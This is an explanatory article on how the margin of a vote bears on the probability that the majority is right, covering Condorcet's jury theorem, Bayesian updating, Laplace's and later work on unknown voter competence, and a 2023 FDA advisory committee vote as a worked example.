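# What a Vote Margin Implies About the Probability That the Majority Is Right

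## The probability that a majority is right, before and after the count

When a group votes on a question that has a right answer, the count is evidence about what that answer is. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the majority, the reliability of the voters, and several other factors that the count alone doesn't reveal. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first probabilistic theory of the problem in 1785. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have since studied it, mostly for juries, committees and electorates, and recently for panels of AI systems that all answer the same question.

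On 12 May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked one of its advisory committees whether to support accelerated approval of SRP-9001, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 74th Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) list this as the only question for a vote. Eight advisers voted yes and six voted no; Fierce Biotech, in *FDA advisers narrowly vote in favor of Sarepta's DMD gene therapy*, reported no abstentions. The absolute margin (majority votes minus minority votes) was therefore two, and the majority's vote share was 57 per cent. If the question had a right answer, how probable is it that the eight had found it?

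### Two probabilities

The probability that a majority of the committee will be right, calculated before anyone votes, can differ noticeably from the probability that this majority of eight against six is right, calculated after the count. It is easy to give one when the other is needed.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, computed the probability that the majority is right before and after the count for a panel of fourteen, the same size as the FDA's. Their advisers are AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Each adviser judges independently and has a competence of 0.7, meaning a 0.7 probability of voting for the right answer. A fair coin breaks ties. Before the vote, the majority has a 0.938 probability of being right. After an 8 to 6 split, that probability is 0.845. For the same advisers, the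 chance of error has risen from about 6 in 100 to more than 15 in 100.

To see where the drop comes from, imagine the panel answering 10,000 questions of equal difficulty. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of right votes, predicts these results:

| Tally | Questions | Majority right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 7 | 618 | 309 (by coin toss) | 50% |
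| 8 to 6 | 1,494 | 1,262 | 84.5% |
| 9 to 5 | 2,029 | 1,963 | 96.7% |
| 10 to 4 | 2,305 | 2,290 | 99.4% |
| 11 to 3 or wider | 3,554 | 3,552 | 99.9% |

The panel is right on 9,376 of the 10,000 questions, a probability of about 0.938. This is an average over every tally the panel might produce, and most of those are a good deal wider than 8 to 6. Once the votes are counted, only the table row for that tally matters. The probability that the majority is right is lower than the average after an 8 to 6 vote and higher after a 10 to 4 vote.

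Imperfect voters who judge independently will disagree, so dissent alone is not a bad sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a panel of fourteen such advisers, each with a 0.7 probability of being right, has at least two votes on each side about 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than its majority is right. With twenty advisers at 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet a split of that kind still appears in about 61 per cent of votes. An observer should consider how narrow the result is, and Sasahara and colleagues accordingly regard some loss of trust after an 8 to 6 vote as reasonable.

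### The jury theorem

The probability that one can compute before the count is the subject of Condorcet's jury theorem. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, sets out its classical assumptions. There are two possible answers, one of them true. Every voter has the same competence, it is greater than one half, and it is the same whichever answer is true. The votes are independent, in the sense that once the truth is fixed, one voter's vote gives no information about another's. It follows that a majority is more likely to be right than wrong, and that its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. At a competence of 0.7, one adviser is right with probability 0.7, three with 0.784 and thirteen with 0.938. (The fourteenth adds nothing, since a panel of even size can tie.)

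Few writers now accept that majorities in real electorates approach certainty as the number of voters grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this conclusion incorrect in almost all real applications, chiefly because voters share evidence and circumstances and so tend to make the same mistakes. A less obvious problem is that the competence figure has to hold for the question at hand. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of fourteen advisers who face an equal mix of hard questions, on which each adviser's competence is 0.51, and easy ones, on which it is 0.89. Average competence is still 0.7, but the probability that the majority is right falls to about 0.765.

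The jury theorem ignores the margin and gives the probability that a majority will vote for an answer, given that the answer is true. List calls this the "global" perspective, and it suits somebody who is choosing a voting rule for many future cases. A court or a doctor who already has the result faces the "local" problem of finding the probability that an answer is true, given the votes. The two probabilities are equal if the number of voters is odd, both answers were equally probable beforehand, and one learns only which side won. But the size of the majority is further evidence, and List argues that it is better to use all the evidence one has.

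### From the votes to the truth

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the step backwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of four fifths:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that an answer is right, judged before the count. The posterior is the probability that the majority's answer is right, given the tally. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the tally if the majority is right, divided by its probability if the majority is wrong.

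The probability that the fourteen advisers cast eight yes votes and six no votes is 0.126 if yes is the right answer and 0.023 if no is. The likelihood ratio is about 5.44. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 5.44 to 1 and the posterior probability that yes is right is 5.44/6.44, or 0.845.

If only one in ten of the treatments that come before such a panel deserves approval, the prior odds in favour of yes are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 5.44 to 9. The vote raises the probability that the eight are right from 0.10 to about 0.38, so the majority is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the same panel had voted 8 to 6 against approval, the odds that the majority was right would be 9 times 5.44, or 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

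This is consistent with the figure of 0.845, which Sasahara and colleagues derived without a prior. Among all 8 to 6 votes, whether for yes or for no, 84.5 per cent of the majorities are right whatever the prior is, provided the advisers recognise both answers equally well. That figure is correct for someone who knows the margin but not the winner. Most people who read a result also know the winner, so the prior matters for them. Condorcet's own formula for the margin omits the prior, and List corrects this.

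### What the question presupposes

This arithmetic assumes that there are two options, that one of them is right independently of the vote, and that the votes express judgments about which one is right. The last two assumptions are more fundamental than the first, which is mostly a convenience, since theorists have extended the jury theorem to plurality votes among several options.

Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" behind jury theorems. This assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) allows for logical facts (is this argument valid?), empirical ones (how warm will the planet be in 2100?) and normative ones (should parliament spend more on health?). People who think societies construct their moral facts can also use the theorems, as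 long as those facts were constructed before the vote. The assumption excludes answers that are right because they won. Some critics have held that political questions have only answers of that kind. The economist Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections.

A question put to a vote can have a right answer that nobody can look up. After the 2023 vote, the FDA approved SRP-9001 under the name Elevidys, and later widened the approval to patients who could no longer walk. BioPharma Dive reported that three of the agency's review teams and two top officials had recommended rejecting the wider application, and that Peter Marks, the head of the responsible centre, overruled them. The FDA (2025) has since added a boxed warning about serious liver injury and limited the treatment to patients who can walk.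 These events do not show whether the eight were right, because the 2023 vote concerned only patients who could walk. A posterior is most useful when, as here, no later event shows whether the votes were right.

The requirement that votes express judgments can fail even when all the voters want the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror, one of nine, who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are evenly split. Four competent colleagues would then think the defendant innocent, which makes guilt less likely than she had supposed, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit unanimously although each believes the defendant is guilty, and an observer who takes the tally at face value will count it as evidence of innocence when the jurors' beliefs are evidence of guilt. It is uncertain how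 often this happens. The Encyclopedia points out that in a large electorate the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote sincerely outweighs this reasoning, but the problem is more serious on a small committee.

### When a vote expresses interests or values

In many votes, people express preferences rather than judgments about a common fact. If the right outcome is by definition what most of them want, the majority is certain to be right whether the vote is 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. A wider margin shows that more of the voters share the preference, but it can't raise the probability that the majority is right, which is already 1.

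Whether a majority can be right depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the example of the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain collects preferences, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" collects judgments. The ballot paper used "should", and whether there is a fact about what a country should do depends on how one reads that word and on one's view of ethics. Voters may well have read it differently from one another, in which case the tally combined answers to different questions.

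Probability matters again if people can be mistaken about their own interests. Suppose that a measure would benefit 510 of 1,000 voters and harm the other 490, and that each voter recognises his or her own interest with a probability of 0.8. The expected result is 506 to 494, but chance variation in the number of errors shifts it by about a dozen votes either way, so the measure wins with a probability of only about 0.68. With a million voters in the same proportions, it almost certainly wins. However, the majority is then right only that the measure benefits more people than it harms. The count does not measure the size of the gains and losses, so 510 people who each gain a little can outvote 490 who each lose a great deal.

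The word "competence" is also ambiguous. Edelman (2002), in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, observes that "each voter is right with probability two thirds" can describe a panel of experts who are right on two thirds of the issues in their field, or voters drawn at random from a population two thirds of whom would give a certain answer. In the second case, "right" may mean only "what most of the population would say". The calculations are the same in both cases. If a population is known to divide 70 to 30 on some issue, and either side is equally likely to be the larger, then an 8 to 6 vote in a random sample makes it 0.845 probable that the eight hold the more popular opinion, but it gives no support to the opinion itself.

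The FDA committee's vote mixed judgments of fact with judgments about acceptable risk. According to BioWorld's *Sarepta's DMD gene therapy squeaks past adcom with 8-6 vote*, the question was whether "the overall considerations of benefit and risk", given the uncertainties, supported accelerated approval. Two advisers could agree on every probability of benefit and harm and still vote on opposite sides because one would accept more risk on behalf of children with a fatal disease. Some of the six votes against may have reflected that kind of difference, but nobody can tell from the tally how many. The committee also discussed a more factual question, whether the amount of a protein that the therapy makes the body produce was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but did not vote on it.

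In 2026, the same committee voted on a more factual question about deramiocel, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to AJMC's *FDA Advisory Panel Votes Against Approval of Deramiocel for DMD* (2026), its members voted 9 to 3 that the available data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. Members could still apply different standards for "substantial", but this leaves far less room for disagreement about standards than weighing benefit against risk does, so the majority can be right or wrong in nearly the sense the arithmetic requires.

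## The margin when all voters are equally reliable

The likelihood ratio of 5.44 for an 8 to 6 vote came from dividing one binomial probability by another. A shorter calculation gives the same number and also shows which parts of a tally count as evidence and which cancel out. It keeps the jury theorem's assumptions and treats the voters' common competence, p, as known.

### From single ballots to the margin

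Suppose that yes beats no by h votes to k. If yes is right, each of the h yes voters judged correctly, which has probability p, and each of the k no voters judged wrongly, which has probability 1 − p. Since the votes are independent, the probabilities multiply, and that particular set of ballots has probability pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If no is right, it was the yes voters who erred, and the same ballots have probability (1 − p)ʰpᵏ. Many different sets of ballots add up to h against k, but there are equally many in both cases, so their number cancels in the division. What remains, with m for the absolute margin h − k, is

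likelihood ratio = pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p)ʰpᵏ = (p/(1 − p))ᵐ

At a competence of 0.7, p/(1 − p) is 7/3. Each yes ballot multiplies the odds that yes is right by 7/3, and each no ballot divides them by 7/3. With eight yes ballots and six no ballots, counted in any order, the no ballots cancel six of the yes ballots. The two remaining yes ballots leave the odds multiplied by (7/3)², or about 5.44.

If both answers were equally probable beforehand, turning the odds back into a probability gives Condorcet's formula:

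posterior = pᵐ ÷ (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

For the panel of fourteen this is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845, as before. Neither the number of voters nor the vote share appears in the formula, so if voters of the same competence split 100 to 98 or 5,001 to 4,999, the probability that the majority is right would also be 0.845.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) write the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as m times log(p/(1 − p)). Its sign depends only on which side has more votes. They conclude that, with even prior odds, no other rule for deciding from the votes makes fewer errors than siding with the majority, however narrow.

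### Condorcet's voters and Laplace's witnesses

Condorcet reached the formula near the start of his *Essai* of 1785, a book on the probability of majority decisions. He writes v (for *vérité*) for the probability that a voter decides correctly and e (for *erreur*) for the probability that he decides wrongly. He then compares the combinations of votes that favour the truth with those that favour error, as above. He is less careful in his introduction for non-mathematicians, where he equates the probability that a future decision will be correct with the probability that a decision already given is correct. The two are equal only for someone who doesn't know how the votes were split.

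Condorcet uses the formula to judge voting rules. He requires, among other things, that a decision should probably be correct even when it passed by the smallest majority the rule allows. Because the formula contains only the margin, it is most natural to state that smallest majority as a number of votes. In a passage that List quotes, Condorcet's translators Iain McLean and Fiona Hewitt observe that one should speak of "a majority of 8" and not of "a two-thirds majority", and that Condorcet did so in most of his later work.

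Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* reports that Condorcet repeatedly ranks voter competence above every other feature of a voting process. The formula supports this ranking, since a margin of 100 among voters with a competence of 0.51 multiplies the odds that the majority is right by about 55, while a margin of two among voters with a competence of 0.9 multiplies them by 81.

The same cancellation occurs in the theory of testimony. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his *Théorie analytique des probabilités*, Laplace considers witnesses who each tell the truth with probability p. He finds that if r witnesses affirm a fact and r′ deny it, its probability is "the same as if the fact was attested by r − r′ witnesses". When one affirms and one denies, the probability stays at one half, "the two testimonies destroying themselves reciprocally". Later in the chapter, he likens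 court judgments to testimony.

Laplace also sees that the result depends on having only two possible answers. Suppose somebody draws one ticket from an urn of 100, and two witnesses, each truthful only half the time, independently name the same ticket. His formula makes it 99 per cent probable that they are right, because two liars choosing at random would seldom name the same wrong ticket. If the urn held only two tickets, their agreement would be worthless as evidence. In a two-option vote, everybody who is wrong chooses the same option, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with more options.

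### Putting the prior back

Laplace warns that his formula for several witnesses applies only if the fact was as likely as not beforehand. For a single witness, he works out a case where the two possibilities were not equally likely. One ball is drawn from an urn holding one white ball and many black ones, and the witness reports that it was white. If the urn holds 1,000 balls and the witness is right nine times in ten, the prior odds of white are 1 to 999. The report multiplies those odds by nine, so the probability that the ball was white is still below 1 per cent. If three such witnesses all reported white, the probability would rise to 42 per cent, and with four it would rise to 87 per cent.

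List proves the general result for votes. If r is now the prior probability of the answer that won, then

posterior odds = r/(1 − r) × (p/(1 − p))ᵐ

or, as a probability,

posterior = rpᵐ ÷ (rpᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

Condorcet's formula is the special case in which r is one half. The table below gives the posterior for three levels of competence, three margins and four priors.

| Competence | Margin | Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
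|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.520 | 0.907 |
| 0.51 | 6 | 1.27 | 0.013 | 0.124 | 0.560 | 0.920 |
| 0.51 | 14 | 1.75 | 0.017 | 0.163 | 0.636 | 0.940 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.953 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 11.4 | 0.103 | 0.559 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 292 | 0.747 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5.44 | 0.052 | 0.377 | 0.845 | 0.980 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 161 | 0.620 | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.9993 |
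| 0.7 | 14 | 141,800 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

A margin of 14 changes the observer's belief only slightly when voters are barely more reliable than a coin toss, but it outweighs any of these priors when voters have a competence of 0.7.

This bears on what the losing side should think. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, presents what he calls a Convincing Majorities Theorem, a form of Bayes's theorem by which the number of votes separating the sides can be evidence strong enough to persuade even sceptical members of the minority. Take somebody who gave the winning answer a probability of only 0.1 before the vote. If competence is 0.6 and the margin is 14, she should now give it 0.97. (Her own ballot is already in the tally, so the 0.1 has to leave out whatever private judgment led her to cast it. Otherwise she counts that judgment twice.)

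### Twelve to nil against 507 to 493

List illustrates the formula by comparing two juries whose members are all equally competent. In the first, all 12 jurors vote guilty. In the second, 507 of 1,000 jurors vote guilty and 493 vote innocent. The second verdict is more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 votes and the first jury's is 12, even though the second majority has only 50.7 per cent of the vote and the first has 100 per cent.

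At a competence of 0.6 and even prior odds, the posterior probability that the majority is right is 0.992 for the unanimous twelve and 0.997 for the 507. The chance of error is about 1 in 131 in the small jury and 1 in 293 in the large one. At a competence of 0.51, the posteriors are 0.618 and 0.636. The large jury's majority is more likely to be right at every competence above one half and below 1, but never by much, since its margin is only two votes larger.

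This result does not depend on the chosen prior. In every column of the table, a larger margin gives a higher posterior, as long as competence stays the same. List makes the point in general by using only the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the votes support an answer, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The ratio is (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, so it rises with the margin and depends on nothing else about the tally. Two judges with different priors about guilt will end with different probabilities, but they will agree that the votes of the large jury multiplied the odds of guilt by 292 and those of the small jury by 130.

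List also checks several other measures of evidential support that philosophers have proposed. The difference between posterior and prior and the ratio of posterior to prior both rank tallies in the same order as the margin. List adds that both measures increase with the prior, but this is a slip. For an 8 to 6 vote at a competence of 0.7, the ratio falls from 3.8 at a prior of 0.1 to 1.1 at a prior of 0.9. The margin loses its special role under one measure, which compares the probability of guilt given this exact tally with its probability given any other tally. List follows the philosopher Branden Fitelson in finding that measure implausible on other grounds, so the exception matters little.

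A more serious limit is that the result holds only if voters recognise guilt and innocence equally well. List shows that if they do not, the margin alone does not determine the probability that the majority is right.

### When some voters are better judges than others

The ballot-by-ballot derivation also works when voters differ in competence, with each ballot multiplying or dividing the odds by that voter's own p/(1 − p). Laplace's formula for two agreeing witnesses of unequal veracity, p and p′, is an example. With an even prior, it gives odds of pp′ to (1 − p)(1 − p′) that they are right. In logarithms, each vote has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the greater total weight is more probable. The weight is zero for a voter with a competence of one half and negative for a voter below that, whose vote for yes is evidence for no.

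Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) states this as a theorem about voting rules. If votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a majority of votes weighted in this way is the rule most likely to give the right answer. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush reached the same result independently in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Engineers had known the mathematics since the 1960s as a method for recognising patterns and building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

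Shapley and Grofman's main example is a group of five in which two voters have a competence of 0.9 and three have a competence of 0.6. If the two more competent voters vote yes and the other three vote no, the yes votes multiply the odds in favour of yes by 9 × 9, or 81, and the no votes divide them by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375. With even prior odds, the result is 24 to 1 in favour of yes, so the majority has a 4 per cent chance of being right.

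If a vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, a vote from a judge with a competence of 0.9 weighs 2.20 and a vote from one with a competence of 0.6 weighs 0.41, so the first counts about 5.4 times as much. It therefore takes six voters at 0.6, all agreeing, to outweigh one at 0.9. At a competence of 0.51, it takes 55.

Shapley and Grofman calculate that, over many questions, a simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than letting one of the better judges decide alone (0.900). The weighted rule reaches 0.927. It follows the two better judges when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, so even mediocre voters contribute something.

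To apply the weights, an observer has to know who voted which way, and a published tally often doesn't reveal that. For these five voters, a 3 to 2 result can arise in three ways:

| Who formed the majority | Share of all 3 to 2 results | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both better judges and one other | 56% | 0.98 |
| One better judge and two others | 31% | 0.60 |
| The three others | 13% | 0.04 |

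Someone who sees only that the vote was 3 to 2 must average over the rows, which gives a probability of 0.74 that the majority is right. Learning who voted which way can raise that probability to near certainty or lower it far below one half. If all five voters had the group's mean competence of 0.72, the simple formula would give 0.72 after a 3 to 2 vote. The margin rule is therefore an approximation for a secret ballot among unequally reliable voters.

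Shapley and Grofman found it striking that a voter's best weight depends only on that voter's competence, not on the size of the group or the ability of its other members. The voter's influence, however, does depend on the rest of the group. In a group of three with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third voter outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow that voter. If the first voter's competence rises to 0.65, that voter's weight rises to 0.62, the first two can outvote the third, and the best rule is a simple majority. *Are two better than one* shows that, in general, majority rule in a group of three beats deferring to the best judge if each pair of weights adds up to more than the third.

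The prior can also be measured in votes, so an improbable answer starts out behind. A prior of 0.1 for yes means odds of 1 to 9, which is equivalent to one no vote from a judge with a competence of 0.9, or to between five and six no votes from judges with a competence of 0.6.

### Why vote share still seems to matter

On the stated assumptions, a vote of 507 to 493 for guilt is stronger evidence than a vote of twelve to nil, though many people who follow the derivation still feel otherwise. The larger vote consists of fourteen guilty votes and 493 pairs of jurors, with one juror in each pair voting guilty and the other innocent. Each pair multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5 and then divides them by 1.5, so the pairs leave the odds unchanged. The remaining fourteen guilty votes are stronger evidence than twelve with none against.

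Part of the resistance probably comes from experience with groups of a fixed size. The margin equals n(2s − 1), where n is the number of votes and s is the majority's share, so in a twelve-member jury a larger share always means a larger margin, and either measure can be used. When groups differ in size, the same share can give very different margins. A share of 51 per cent is a margin of 2 among 100 voters and 20,000 among a million.

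Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme the proportion in a sample is) from its weight (how reliable the sample is). The margin combines the two, as 12 × 1 = 12 for the small jury and 1,000 × 0.014 = 14 for the large one. People who judge from samples tend to neglect sample size, and anyone who does so here will compare only 1 with 0.014 and conclude that the small jury is more likely to be right.

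Vote share can also matter for reasons unrelated to the probability that the majority is right. List allows that requiring a large proportion of the votes may protect minorities or make a decision more legitimate.

The best reason for unease is that 507 to 493 is a very strange result for jurors with a competence of 0.6, because about 600 of the 1,000 should have been right. The probability of exactly this tally is roughly one in 1.9 billion if the majority is right and one in 550 billion if it is wrong. The formula uses only the ratio of these two probabilities, 292, so its result does not depend on how small they both are. Most observers who saw a thousand jurors split almost evenly would sooner doubt that the jurors' competence was 0.6 than believe in such a coincidence. Twelve unanimous jurors would give them no reason to think competence was lower than 0.6.

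## Inferring the voters' reliability from the same tally

When a thousand jurors divide 507 to 493, the split is evidence of how reliable they are. Laplace included this evidence in the calculation in a supplement to his *Théorie analytique*. In *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle* (1816), he considers a tribunal of 1,001 judges that splits 501 to 500. If each judge had much more than an even chance of being right, a majority of one would be unlikely, so the judges' competence on this case must be barely above one half. If all 1,001 agree, their competence must be close to 1, unless some shared prejudice misled them.

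An observer who doesn't know how hard the case was therefore has no fixed value of p to put into Condorcet's formula, and has to infer p from the same votes they use to judge whether the majority is right.

### Laplace's formula

Laplace assumes that p lies between ½ and 1, with every value in that range equally probable beforehand, and that the two answers are equally probable too. For any particular p, Condorcet's formula gives the probability that a majority of h against k is right:

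pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ ÷ [pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ + (1 − p)ʰpᵏ]

The tally also makes some values of p more probable than others. By Bayes's theorem, the weight of each value is proportional to the probability of the tally at that value. This probability is proportional to the expression in square brackets, whose two terms cover a right majority and a wrong one. Multiplying the formula by the weight cancels the brackets and leaves pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. The last step is to add this up over all values of p from ½ to 1 and divide by the total weight:

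posterior = ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ dp from ½ to 1 ÷ ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ dp from 0 to 1

(The second integral starts at 0 because the second term in the brackets, taken from ½ to 1, has the same area as the first term taken from 0 to ½.) The chance of error is the same fraction with the upper integral running from 0 to ½. Laplace works it out as a sum of k + 1 terms:

chance of error = [1 + (n + 1) + (n + 1)n/2 + …] ÷ 2ⁿ⁺¹

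This equals the probability of getting at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin. Dropping n + 1 points at random on a line from 0 to 1 shows why. One of the points has h points to its left and k to its right, and the probability that it lands near a position x is proportional to xʰ(1 − x)ᵏ, the expression in the integrals. That point is in the left half of the line exactly when at most k of the n + 1 points are in the right half, and each point has an even chance of being there.

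| Tally | Equivalent result with a fair coin | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | no heads in 13 tosses | 1/8192, or 0.0001 |
| 8 to 4 | at most 4 heads in 13 | 1093/8192, or 0.133 |
| 5 to 3 | at most 3 heads in 9 | 65/256, or 0.254 |
| 7 to 5 | at most 5 heads in 13 | 2380/8192, or 0.291 |
| 112 to 100 | at most 100 heads in 213 | about 0.21 |

These figures agree with Laplace's, which cover every case except 7 to 5. For 112 to 100 he gives 1/4.889, which the text prints with a French decimal comma as 1/4,889, so it looks like one in nearly five thousand. The mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson applied the formula to the 7 to 5 case in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837) and put the chance of error after such a conviction at almost 2/7.

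For larger votes, the chance of error is easy to approximate. The number of heads in n + 1 tosses has a mean of (n + 1)/2 and a standard deviation of √(n + 1)/2, so the chance of error is roughly the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than m/√(n + 1) standard deviations below its mean. For an 8 to 4 vote, that distance is 4/√13, or 1.11 standard deviations, and the approximate chance of error is 0.134, against an exact 0.133. The approximation is poor for lopsided votes in small groups. For a 12 to 0 vote, it gives 0.0004, more than three times the exact figure.

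### The opposed votes no longer cancel

Laplace reports that the English House of Lords required a majority of twelve votes to convict, however many peers voted. He calls it a great error to let opposed votes cancel and treat this majority as equivalent to a unanimous jury of twelve, because a hundred votes for acquittal suggest that the evidence was far from convincing. He had let opposed testimonies cancel in his chapter on witnesses, but there he knew how truthful each witness was.

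He concludes that cutting the French special tribunals from eight judges to six, and the votes needed to convict from five to four, would lower the chance of error from 0.254 to 0.227 while keeping the margin at two. With a fixed margin, the chance of error rises as the court grows, but with a fixed share of the votes it falls. Under a two-thirds rule, it is 0.227 with six judges and 0.133 with twelve.

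Treating competence as unknown reverses List's comparison of two juries. The unanimous jury of twelve now has a 0.9999 probability of being right, and the majority in the 507 to 493 vote has a probability of only 0.671. For the FDA committee's 8 to 6 vote on SRP-9001, the probability that the majority was right is 0.696, down from 0.845 when each adviser's competence was assumed to be 0.7.

The same problem arose in online labour markets. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) studies a rule that collects votes on a yes-or-no task until one answer leads by a chosen margin. Users of Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, complained that a 7 to 2 vote is not the same as a 6 to 1 vote, even though the margin is 5 in both, and the site eventually dropped the rule from its standard options. Laplace's formula gives a chance of error of 0.055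 after a 7 to 2 vote and 0.035 after a 6 to 1 vote, so by that formula the users were right, though the difference is modest.

### Romeijn and Atkinson's model

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, reached the same integral from a model that looks more general. In their model, jurors have one competence for recognising guilt and another for recognising innocence. Both are unknown, and each is equally likely to take any value between ½ and 1.

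The model has only one unknown because a defendant is either guilty or innocent, so only one of the two competences affects the vote. Let x be the probability that a juror votes guilty. If the defendant is guilty, x is the competence for recognising guilt and lies above ½. If he is innocent, x is 1 minus the competence for recognising innocence and lies below ½. Before the vote, every value of x from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally probable. The probability of guilt after the vote is the probability that x exceeds ½. This is 0.9995 for a vote of 10 to 0 but 0.884 for a vote of 56 to 44, even though the second margin is larger.

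Romeijn and Atkinson argue that the votes change only the probabilities of the different values of x, and that the probability of guilt follows from those without further use of the data. This is their reply to the objection that the method uses the votes twice, once to estimate competence and again to judge guilt.

They also prove that adding one vote to each side always lowers the probability that the majority is right. With a margin of two, the probability is 0.875 for 2 to 0, 0.813 for 3 to 1, 0.746 for 5 to 3 and 0.556 for 101 to 99. A pair of opposed votes is most probable when jurors are right about half the time. If the majority is wrong, jurors have erred often and are probably close to that level, whereas if it is right they may be much more reliable. The extra pair is therefore slightly more probable if the majority is wrong than if it is right.

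### The square root of the number of votes

If the margin stays fixed as the number of voters, n, grows, the probability that the majority is right falls towards ½. If the margin grows faster than √n, the probability rises towards 1. Romeijn and Atkinson prove both results. Between these cases, by the normal approximation, a margin of √n gives a probability of about 0.84 in a group of almost any size, 2√n gives about 0.977, and 3√n gives about 0.999.

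| Voters | Margin of 14 | Margin of √n | Share of 51 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.918 | 0.840 | 0.579 |
| 10,000 | 0.556 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.506 | 0.841 | over 0.9999 |

A 51% to 49% split is therefore weak evidence that the majority is right when there are a hundred voters, but overwhelming evidence when there are a million. A 90% to 10% split is already overwhelming with a hundred voters, since the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 10¹⁷. These results still assume that the voters are independent and that their competence is at least one half.

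If every voter is at least as reliable as a coin toss, a majority can be wrong only by chance. The square root arises because n coin tosses typically produce a margin of about √n. A wrong majority with a much larger margin is therefore very improbable.

### When a tally contradicts the assumed competence

Romeijn and Atkinson also use the tally to check an assumed competence p. They test whether the observed margin lies within two standard deviations of the margin expected for that p. If it doesn't, the vote would be very unlikely at that competence. For a vote of 10 to 0, p passes only if it is at least 0.71, and for 56 to 44, only if it is between 0.46 and 0.66. (These ranges correct the formula printed in the paper, which omits a factor of two and gives narrower ranges.) No single competence passes for both juries, which suggests that one of them found its question harder.

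The check is far stricter in a mass vote. Suppose that 100 million independent voters each have a competence of 0.51, which seems a cautious assumption. The expected margin is 2 million votes, with a standard deviation of about 10,000. If the actual result is 50.1 per cent to 49.9, the margin is 200,000, which is 180 standard deviations below the expected value. This result effectively rules out independent voters with a competence of 0.51, so Condorcet's formula with p = 0.51 is useless here, however high a probability it gives.

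With Laplace's prior, the majority is still almost certainly right, even though its voters are evidently close to tossing coins. A margin of 200,000 is 20 times √n, and the chance of error is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. If the majority is right, competence is about 0.501, and 100 million voters who are each right that often will almost certainly produce a majority for the right answer. If it is wrong, voters who are each at least as likely to be right as a coin toss have put the wrong answer 200,000 votes ahead, when chance would typically produce a lead of about 10,000.

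So not knowing where the voters' competence lies between ½ and 1 doesn't make the result of a mass vote uncertain. Even a majority of 50.015 per cent, which is a margin of 30,000 in 100 million votes, would leave a chance of error of only about 1 in 740. Anyone who doubts that a 50.1 per cent majority is right must doubt either that the votes are independent or that competence can't be below one half.

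### The ability of the jurors and the prior

When the French Chambers debated the jury law in 1835, speakers cited Laplace's formula as proof that convictions by seven votes to five must include a great many mistakes. Poisson gave his reasons for rejecting the formula that same year in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle*.

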